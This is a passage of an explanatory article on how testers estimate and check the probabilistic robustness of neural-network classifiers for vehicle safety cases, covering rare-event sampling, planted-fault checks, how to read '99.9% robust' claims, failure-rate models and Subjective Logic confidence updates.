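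If a rare-event run has not converged, its estimate typically keeps rising as the tester adds moves, or varies more between seeds than the theory allows. A single run cannot reveal either symptom. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses multilevel splitting to estimate a violation probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ around one handwritten digit and 1.92 × 10⁻²² around one CIFAR-10 photograph, without an interval for either. Even with perfect sampling, splitting with 1,000 images has a standard error of about 40% at 10⁻¹⁹, so the second and third digits would be meaningless. An assessor who receives such a number should ask for repeated runs with more moves, and rely on the bound from plain sampling if those are not available.

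### Checking the estimator itself

Zhao points out that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing estimators of probabilistic robustness, so testers have to check their own.

The first check is to run the estimator on a problem with a known answer. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so under Gaussian noise its exact p follows from the distance to that boundary. The classifier should have as many inputs as the real network, because random moves get harder in high dimensions. The tester should choose the distance so that p is about as small as the value in the report. If the method gives an upper confidence bound, the tester can repeat the run 1,000 times and count how often the bound falls below the true p. At 95% confidence this should happen about 50 times at most, and 70 or more would clearly indicate a fault.

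A linear classifier is an easy test for an estimator because its margin shrinks steadily as the noise approaches a failure. A harder test uses the real network with a planted fault. The tester picks a random direction and adds a rule that makes the output wrong whenever the noise exceeds 4σ in that direction. This raises the failure probability p to at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the estimator still reports 10⁻¹⁰, it can't find failures that appear abruptly.

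The tester can also compare the estimator with plain sampling where failures are common, which usually means making the noise stronger. Dong and colleagues did this for a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps hospitals assess cancer patients with COVID-19, and their method agreed with 100,000 plain draws. That many draws give a relative standard error of 10% at p = 10⁻³ and 32% at 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁵ they contain about one failure, so the agreement is little evidence about smaller values of p. The comparison is still worth making for any method, because it revealed the unexplained gap between sampling and exact calculation in the ACAS Xu results.

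The last check is to run a gradient attack from many starting points, looking for failure regions that the estimator missed. Whether a failing image casts doubt on a small p depends on its distance from the clean image. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a flat boundary at 6.36σ, and the attack finds a failing image at 4.2σ. A flat boundary at that distance would give p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Either the boundary curves sharply away or the estimator missed most of the failures, and importance sampling centred on the new image can show which.

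### "99.9% robust with 99% confidence"

Suppose a supplier reports that the traffic-sign classifier is "99.9% robust with 99% confidence, 5,000 samples, no failures". The arithmetic is right, because a network with p = 0.1% would have no failures in 5,000 draws only 0.67% of the time. Even 4,603 failure-free draws would have been enough.

"5,000 samples" is ambiguous. It could mean 5,000 noisy copies of one photograph, in which case the bound applies only to that photograph. It could mean one noisy copy of each of 5,000 randomly chosen photographs, which would bound the average violation probability and be far more useful. Or it could mean 100 noisy copies of each of 50 photographs. If the copies of a photograph tend to all pass or all fail, the supplier has only about 50 independent results, and the 99% upper bound on the average is 8.8% instead of 0.1%.

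Suppose the supplier confirms that there was one photograph, with sensor noise of up to ±5, and that the test used the 32-bit network. An assessor can then sort the possible conclusions:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of noisy copies of this photograph fail | Yes, with 99% confidence | 5,000 draws exceed the 4,603 required |
| No noisy copy fails | No | A network with p = 0.01% would pass this test 61% of the time |
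| The classifier reads 99.9% of signs correctly | No | The tester used one sign |
| It copes with rain and motion blur | No | The noise included neither |
| Nobody can fool it with tape | No | An attacker chooses the change |
| It is better than the last version, which failed twice in 5,000 draws | No | If the two were equally good, both failures would fall to the old version a quarter of the time |
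| The 8-bit version in the car is as good | No | Nobody tested it |

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a more general way to make such judgements, based on confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports or refutes a hypothesis. The assessor asks whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if the counter-claim were. Here, a pass is 90 times as likely if p is 0.01% as it is if p is 0.1%, so passing is strong evidence for the lower value over the higher one. But a classifier that fails in the rain would be as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so the 5,000 draws are no evidence for a claim about rain, and increasing them to five million would not change that.

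### Uses in a safety argument

The most direct use of the estimate is to show that the network meets a requirement about sensor noise. If the carmaker requires the classifier to misread at most 0.1% of images under the camera's normal noise, 4,603 draws without a failure support the claim that it meets this limit, provided that each draw uses a new photograph. The safety argument also needs separate evidence that the photographs represent the signs the car will encounter and that the sampled noise matches the camera's.

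A second use is to compare versions, preferably on the same noisy images. Suppose 12 images fool only the old version and 2 fool only the new one. If the versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the new one would be 0.65%. An imperfect noise model matters less here because it affects both versions, but a version that improves under noise may perform worse on other images. Dong and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to detect five kinds of traffic sign. Training on attacked images, which is meant to make a network more robust, lowered its average precision (a score for detection quality, with a maximum of 1) from 0.99 to 0.80 on ordinary test images. For one-way signs, it fell to 0.52.

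The most ambitious use is as an input to a failure-rate model. Dong and colleagues start from the whole vehicle. A team lists hazards by asking what would happen if each piece of data in the system were late, missing or wrong. It then draws a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of component failures, and derives the failure probability that the classifier may have. To find out whether the classifier achieves this, they divide the inputs into small cells, estimate the violation probability λᵢ in each cell, and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls into that cell:

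$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

The result is the average violation probability. In the safety argument, each assumption is a separate claim that needs justification, such as the claim that the collected images follow the same distribution as those in use. The argument covers only classification when an object comes into view, and leaves locating and tracking the object for later work.

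### Useful evidence or false precision?

Dong and colleagues argue that a figure of this kind is more trustworthy than test accuracy because it accounts for how the network behaves around each image and how often such images occur. They admit that some of their assumptions are hard to justify, but doubt that any equally rigorous reliability model for machine learning makes weaker ones. Their argument has some merit, because a carmaker has to decide whether to release a network, and an assessor can challenge a stated assumption more easily than an engineer's general impression.

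Their results also show how a precise figure can mislead. In an example with two inputs, the network misclassified 1.8% of the test data, yet the method gave a violation probability of 0.489% with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. If the test data follow the distribution of inputs in use, as the method assumes, the test error and the violation probability estimate the same quantity. For a second, sparser dataset, the test error was 8.0% and the upper bound was 0.83%.

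The most likely cause is that the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct in cells with no labelled data, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as having no failures. The bound also seems to be miscalculated, because it exceeds the estimate by 1.96 times the printed variance instead of the 1.96 standard deviations the formula requires. Unless the column labelled as variance holds standard deviations, the first bound should be about 0.9%, which is still only half the test error. An assessor can catch problems like these by comparing the final figure with the error rate on labelled data.

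Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) try to express such doubts as numbers in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, which extends earlier work by Herd and Simon Burton to a network that detects traffic cones at simulated roadworks. Subjective Logic divides a total of 1 among belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. This uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, so Herd and colleagues increase it to account for doubts about the quality of the data.

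They then update the claim as the car drives. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation raise belief slightly, while any violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief. This penalty is deliberately harsher than an ordinary Bayesian update. The method treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, although they may show much the same scene. It also relies on the simulator for the true positions of the cones, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

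The belief value is also easy to misread. The formula doesn't include the required detection rate, so 0.956 is essentially the share of cones found and would be the same whether the carmaker required 90% or 99%. For the invented report on the traffic-sign classifier, the formula would give a belief of 0.9996 and an uncertainty of 0.0004, even though the tester used only one photograph. Someone still has to judge how much uncertainty to add for relying on one photograph.

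Other recent work examines how such numbers connect to the rest of the safety case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives the safety case of an object detector a formal structure that ties confidence values to evidence about the network and its operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) credits an earlier reliability framework with bringing statistical evidence into safety cases, but finds that published arguments about machine learning do not fully explain how they fit into the case for the whole system. Zhao supports using these estimates but lists complete case studies, from the network to the vehicle, among the field's open problems.

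The objection that the estimate is falsely precise is therefore strongest when the estimate is used in a failure-rate model, because an error in the weights Opᵢ can outweigh everything learned by sampling. An estimate used to check a noise requirement or compare versions depends on far fewer assumptions, and an assessor can check most of them by repeating the test.
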